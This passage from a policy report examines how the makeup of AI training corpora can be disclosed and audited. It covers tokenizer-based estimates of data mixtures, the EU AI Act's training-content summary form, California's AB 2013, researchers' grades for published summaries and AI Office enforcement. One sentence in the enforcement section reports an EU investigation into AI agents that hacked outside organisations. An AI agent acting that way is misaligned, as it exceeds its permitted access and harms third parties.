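Here aᵢ is the unknown share of text of kind i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that kind after the earlier merges. Because the samples aren't the exact text the tokenizer learned from, there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. A computer therefore searches for the shares that violate the inequalities least.

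Tests of the method used tokenizers trained on known mixtures. The estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 0.06 for mixtures of five programming languages. With five sources of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the typical error was about 1.3 points. The conditions were favourable because the comparison samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia to represent text from the web raised the error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

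They then applied the method to published tokenizers. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Tokenizer | Main estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code |

These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For the first Llama, the method gives 11.3% English web text and 23.1% books, but Meta reported that the model's training mix was 82% web text and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, which is plausible. Without Meta's report, an outsider relying on these estimates would have misjudged the model's training data.

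Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list come from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 reflect Meta's choices. The first OLMo model and DCLM reused a tokenizer trained on the Pile, so the method can't be used to learn about their own corpora. Some later tokenizers aren't available. Anthropic published the one for Claude 1 and 2 but not Claude 3's.

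The method is much less promising for topics. English and Spanish differ in their most common letter pairs, and code has its own punctuation, but pages about health and politics contain mostly the same ordinary words. If "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in health pages and 30.2 times in politics pages, even replacing all the health text with politics would hardly change the order of the merges. Words such as "anaesthetic" do differ in frequency, but they are rare and affect only late merges, where small sampling errors can change the order. Hayase and colleagues didn't test topics, but the larger errors for their five sources suggest that 24 topics would be very difficult to separate.

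Testing the model itself gives outsiders only limited evidence of what a corpus contains. Researchers can check whether the model predicts a particular text unusually well, which might mean that the text was in its training data. But Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many such tests did little better than guessing when the developer had removed duplicates from the data, as most developers do.

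### Which claims each kind of access can confirm

| What the outsider has | Claims they can confirm | Claims they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The full corpus | Every topic and format share, the total size and the amount of duplication | That the model trained on this corpus |
| A random sample, public or confidential | Shares of about 1% or more, within a stated margin | Very small shares, unless the sample is large; the amount of duplication |
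| A data portrait | That a particular text is probably in the corpus | Any share |
| The tokenizer | Rough shares of languages and code in the tokenizer's own training text | Topic or format shares; the model's mix, if it differs |
| The model alone | Almost nothing in the table | Any share |

A random sample measures shares well but is poor at detecting duplication. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains every page three times. An auditor who drew a random sample of 18,800 documents would have only about a 4% chance of seeing two copies of the same page. To check a developer's count of distinct documents, the auditor needs a program that compares document fingerprints across the whole corpus, like the one Elazar and colleagues used. A developer could run that program privately and show the auditor only the result.

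## What disclosure rules require, and what policymakers and end users could gain

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (whoever puts the model on the market) to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This includes providers that give their models away under open licences. They all fill in the same form, provided in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

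### What the EU form asks for

The form covers every stage of training, so it describes the pre-training corpus together with the data used later to turn the model into an assistant.

| Part of the form | What the provider has to give | Anything on topic or format? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Names of provider and model; whether the data includes text, images, audio or video; the size of each, in one of three bands; types of content; languages; latest collection date | Yes, in general words |
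| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | No |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For licensed data, only whether there is any and whether it is text, images and so on; for other private data, names if they are already public, otherwise a general description | No |
| 2.3 Data the provider crawled | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; kinds of content and website; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Yes, in general words |
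| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from | No |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced it | No |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description in words | No |
| 3. Data processing | How the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | No |

The "types of content" field in part 1 comes closest to a composition table. The Commission's examples for text include fiction, non-fiction, scientific text, press publications, legal documents and source code. Most of these are closer to formats than topics, and health isn't among them. The hospital's guide to preparing for an operation would count as non-fiction, as would most of the web. In part 2.3, providers describe the kinds of website they crawled, such as forums, personal blogs and government portals. Neither field requires a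 figure, so a provider can write "scientific text" whether it makes up 0.1% of the corpus or 40%.

The Commission deliberately left out the shares. Under the trade secrets passage of its notice, providers needn't disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The Commission asks only for the overall size, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. So the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled would fall in the same band as DCLM-Baseline, which is 19 times as large.

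The list of domain names also gives limited information. It covers only websites that the provider crawled itself or paid someone else to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took all its web text from there could name and link to the archive without listing any websites. Where a list is required, it could be very long. If it were drawn from as many domain names as Wettig and colleagues found in their sample, the top 10% would be about 1.5 million names. A researcher could sort those names by subject but couldn't calculate topic shares, because providers don't have to state how much text came from each site.

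Providers also do not have to disclose quality filters. Part 3 covers the removal of illegal content, but its instructions exclude "data selection practices", such as choosing pages to make a model more capable. A provider could therefore use a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, which greatly changes the mix of topics, without mentioning it.

These omissions seem inconsistent with one of the Commission's aims, which is to help companies that build on a model to "assess the diversity of the data", because diversity is difficult to judge from a list of content types without amounts. But providers can voluntarily add information in the comment box in each part of the form. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model, used the box in part 1 to explain that their data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative fields and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A developer could put a composition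 table there under the current rules.

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. They may omit information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, if they explain why. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of annual worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

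### What California asks for

California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 2026, though xAI is still challenging it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what the law requires developers of generative AI to post on their websites. They must describe their data sources and what each is for, the number of data points, how they collected and cleaned the data, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. These items do not include the share of the data that each topic or format makes up.

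The state provides no form, so two developers can describe similar data in ways that nobody can compare. The law also doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's Attorney General to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. A novelist whose books are in a corpus would have to show a financial loss from the developer's failure to disclose them, not from the training itself.

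With penalties this small, a vague statement is much less risky for a developer than an admission that could lead to a copyright lawsuit. A table of topics would be safer than a list of works, but the law gives developers no particular reason to make one.

### Who has published an EU summary

For the first few months, only small developers published summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral hadn't replied.

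In March, the same researchers, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the large companies were taking advantage of the year before enforcement began. They argue that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded ones certainly could. That is a good answer to the complaint that the form is a burden, though a company with dozens of data suppliers and a billion users has more to describe than a university project.

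Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which keeps a running count of public summaries and of models that lack one. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models lacked one.

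These two numbers can't be combined into a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's, and Google tends to publish one document for a whole family of models, so it may believe it has already covered some of them. Published summaries can also be hard to find. The lab's researchers say they more or less stumbled on the pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs.

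Four of IBM's Granite models are on the list, even though IBM did very well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Evidently a company can be very open by one standard and still not have a summary that determined researchers can find. Microsoft, meanwhile, has posted summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small models from 2023, although the summaries weren't due until August 2027.

### What the grades measure

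The lab grades each summary separately for transparency and usefulness. Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

To calculate the grades, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form down into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. They score each check 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't, then multiply the score by a weight for the check's importance. The researchers average the results within each part of the form and then across the parts. They leave out checks that don't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data isn't marked down for not describing any.

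| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Apertus is a fully open family of models. Its developers filled in every field, marked the ones that didn't apply, and published the result with the model. The large companies mostly left out details that a reader could act on. As of August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which instalments they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Some answers were too vague to be wrong, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

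OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and to all later releases in its "lifecycle". The Commission allows providers to reuse a summary if the contents would be identical, and requires an update when further training significantly changes them. But a customer who switches to a later release has to trust that OpenAI would have updated the document if the data had changed.

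Part of the gap between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra comes from the kind of data involved. Apertus got full marks for transparency on private, crawled and user data, apparently because it had none to describe. Bria, an image-model company, got an A+ for usefulness after training only on licensed data, for which the form requires almost no information. A high grade therefore shows that the provider filled in the form well, but readers may still not know what is in the corpus. Apertus's lowest transparency score in January was 75%, for general information, which includes types of content.

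The grades are also less exact than they look. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, so the study doesn't show how closely two independent scorers would agree. The published totals also don't quite match the component scores. Bielik's usefulness scores average 83%, consistent with a B+, but the paper gives a total of 71% and a C+. A difference of one grade therefore means little. The difference between an A+ and a D+ is too large for these problems to explain, and it fits the specific omissions the lab describes.

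### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had also contacted developers that hadn't published a summary. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

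Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI didn't immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received requests. On a help page, OpenAI says it publishes its summaries "in accordance with our obligations". In early December the AI Office was still investigating compliance, and the Dublin lab described fines only as a risk that providers faced.

Regulators also have more urgent problems than training data, so vague disclosures about web pages might understandably have to wait. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes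 criticism within the EU that enforcement was slow and under-resourced.

The AI Office gets some outside help through a complaint tool and two channels it has opened, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm making hospital software could use the second channel to report a summary that contained nothing useful to it.

### Questions a policymaker might ask

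The Commission can revise its form, and the simplest way to add composition would be to replace the "types of content" description with a short table of rounded shares. Providers would probably object, citing the promise in the notice to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The Commission could reply that a share rounded to the nearest percent isn't precise, and that it describes subjects rather than sources. Whether the change is worth this dispute depends on what policymakers would learn from the table.

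| Question | Would a composition table answer it? | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is there much medical or legal text? | Largely | Shares within each language and country |
| What kinds of publisher supplied the text? | Only in part | Token shares by type of website owner |
| Did a filter remove a community's writing? | No | Removal rates for different groups of authors |
| Has the balance of subjects changed since the last model? | Yes, if both tables use the same categories and classifier | Error rates, to tell a real change from noise |
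| Did the developer use a particular newspaper? | No | A search of the corpus |

A health ministry that wanted to know about medical text could start with the health row, which would show 6.5% for a corpus like the one Wettig and colleagues labelled. That figure describes English pages, and the EU has 24 official languages, so the ministry would need a separate row of topic shares for each language. The share of news varied widely between the South Slavic collections, and the mix of subjects could easily differ too. If 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus were in Maltese, that would be 1 billion tokens, but Maltese health text would come to 65 million tokens only if the 6.5% share also held for Maltese.

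Legal text raises another difficulty because law differs between countries. Crime & Law could make up a large share of a corpus but consist mostly of American crime reports, and a model trained on that corpus could still do poorly on questions about Polish tenancy law. Pairing topics with formats would separate news about crime from academic writing about law. To find out which country's law the text covers, policymakers would need a jurisdiction label, which WebOrganizer doesn't have.

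A table of formats gives a rough idea of who supplied a corpus. Personal blogs come from individuals, and product pages come from businesses. But a university's research papers, press releases, course pages and job adverts fall under several formats, so no row shows the total for universities. To learn how much text came from universities, newspapers or governments, a policymaker needs token totals for each type of website owner. A developer that kept the web addresses could calculate these by classifying the largest sites in its corpus. These totals would serve the Commission's purposes better than a list of a million names, and developers would probably object to them less.

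Composition tables are least useful for the question about filters. Comparing tables from before and after filtering would show whether a topic had shrunk, but not whether one community had lost more of its writing than others. For instance, the shares of politics, sport and health would not have shown that C4's blocklist removed African American English at a much higher rate than White-aligned English. A removal rate for each group would be more useful, but calculating it requires estimating who wrote each page. Lucy and colleagues managed this for websites whose owners described themselves, but had to leave out everyone else. Labelling authors by dialect or origin also carries privacy risks, so it suits an occasional study better than a compulsory form.

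Perhaps the most practical use for a table is comparing corpora over time. If every provider reported the same 24 topics each year, the AI Office could see whether corpora were converging, or whether a subject was disappearing from all of them. It couldn't tell this from free-text descriptions, however carefully providers wrote them.

### Three fallacies in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in rules about training data and describe each as a gap. In a specification gap, the required disclosures can't achieve the stated goal. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes sure that companies publish the required information and that it is accurate. In an impact gap, the information is available and accurate but doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands.

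One way to find specification gaps is to match each goal with the least disclosure that could achieve it. Disclosure can take the form of documentation, which describes the data, or access, which lets someone examine at least part of it. A person who wants to know whether a corpus contains personal information in general needs only documentation. Someone looking for their own name, or an author looking for a book, needs to be able to query the corpus, and no current rule gives them that right. An auditor who wants to verify that the data represents society needs a large random sample or the whole corpus.

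A composition table suits a narrow documentation goal, such as showing people how a corpus is divided between subjects. It would be a mistake to justify it as a protection for privacy or copyright. The Commission's form is already open to this criticism, because its notice lists intellectual property, data protection, cultural diversity, research and competition among the form's purposes. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a clear objective and design the disclosure around it.

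They also warn against expecting too much from representative data. Developers can give more weight to a minority's views later in training, so a model trained on lopsided data can still be fair. Balancing the corpus also doesn't guarantee a fair model. A low share for some subject gives a policymaker reason to test the model on it, but doesn't show that the model has a fault.

Shen and colleagues' main example of an enforcement gap is the American nutrition label, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It then stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues expect AI disclosures to be even harder to verify, because government agencies employ many food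 scientists but few AI experts.

A table of topic shares is easier to check than a description in words. An auditor with a random sample could disprove a false claim that science makes up 4% of the data, whereas a claim that the data includes scientific text is almost impossible to disprove. Checking a claimed health share of 6.5% to within half a percentage point takes about 9,300 documents. At thirty seconds each, that is 78 hours of reading, or about two working weeks for one person, which even a unit of 36 people could manage for a few models a year. The unit would, however, need a sample from the developer. The AI Office already has the power to demand information, but according to the notice, it will supervise the summaries without checking whether specific works are in the data. It would have to decide that sampling for topic shares is a different exercise. California would first need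 to give an agency the job of checking.

The impact gap is the hardest for a table to close. Shen and colleagues give three reasons why accurate information can fail to change anything. People may not understand it, they may have no better product to switch to, and companies may respond in ways policymakers didn't intend.

The second problem could be serious for pre-training data. If developers all start from much the same public text, as Open Future suggests, their tables might look too similar to help customers choose. But filters can produce very different mixes from the same text, as FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's did. Outsiders can't tell how much commercial corpora differ until several large developers publish tables.

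As an example of the third problem, Shen and colleagues describe what happened when American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen. More products began to list sesame as an ingredient, because over-reporting it was less risky than leaving it out. Developers could inflate topic shares in a similar way. If hospitals started to prefer models trained on plenty of health text, a developer could raise its reported share by repeating pages, adding adverts for vitamins, or choosing a broad definition of health. A fixed taxonomy would prevent developers from choosing their own definition, and a count of distinct tokens would expose the repetition, but only a check on quality would reveal the adverts.

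### Would a table help people choose a model?

The evidence on this question is limited. Shen and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of disclosure, most of it discouraging. Americans who take out federal home loans may face 50 different disclosure forms, and having so many makes the risks harder to understand. Privacy policies have the same problem. These examples are good evidence that people ignore or misread long documents, but they don't show how people would use information about training data. A table of 24 rows isn't long, and choosing a chatbot is a different sort of decision from taking out a mortgage.

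Most individuals probably wouldn't use this documentation. Someone who wants help with a letter can try two chatbots in the time it takes to read about one corpus. Shen and colleagues think that rules should mainly serve intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn complicated disclosures into advice. The Dublin lab already does this with grades such as D+, which anyone can understand, because hardly anyone would read 80 public summaries. A consumer group could likewise use composition tables, for example to point out which models had learned from very little text in a particular language.

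Organisations have more to gain, because they choose a model for many people and for a known purpose. Even so, a hospital would learn more from testing the model than from reading about its data. If staff wrote 200 typical questions from patients and the model answered 180 correctly, they could estimate its accuracy on such questions at 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. They could not work that out from the share of health text in the training data. The table would be more helpful in deciding what to test. If it showed almost nothing on veterinary medicine, or very few health pages written as advice to patients, the hospital could write extra questions on those subjects or ask the supplier about them.

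A table could also mislead. A hurried buyer might take "12% health" as a sign that a model gives sound medical advice, even if much of that text was advertising. A fairly simple trial could show whether people would make this mistake.

Researchers could ask people who buy software for hospitals to choose between two models for answering patients' questions, having first measured which one answers better. Half the participants would see the price and some general test scores. The other half would see the same information and a composition table. Suppose that half of the first group chose the better model, as they would by guessing, and the researchers wanted to be able to detect a rise to 60% in the second group. The number of people needed in each group is

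n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

or about 385. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Finding 770 hospital buyers would be difficult, so the researchers might have to settle for office workers in general, whose choices could be different.

The trial should include a second pair of models, in which the model with more health text gives worse answers. If the table helped people with the first pair but led them to the wrong model in the second, they would be choosing whichever model had the bigger number. The researchers could then test whether a short warning, or a second column for the reliability of the text, corrected the mistake.
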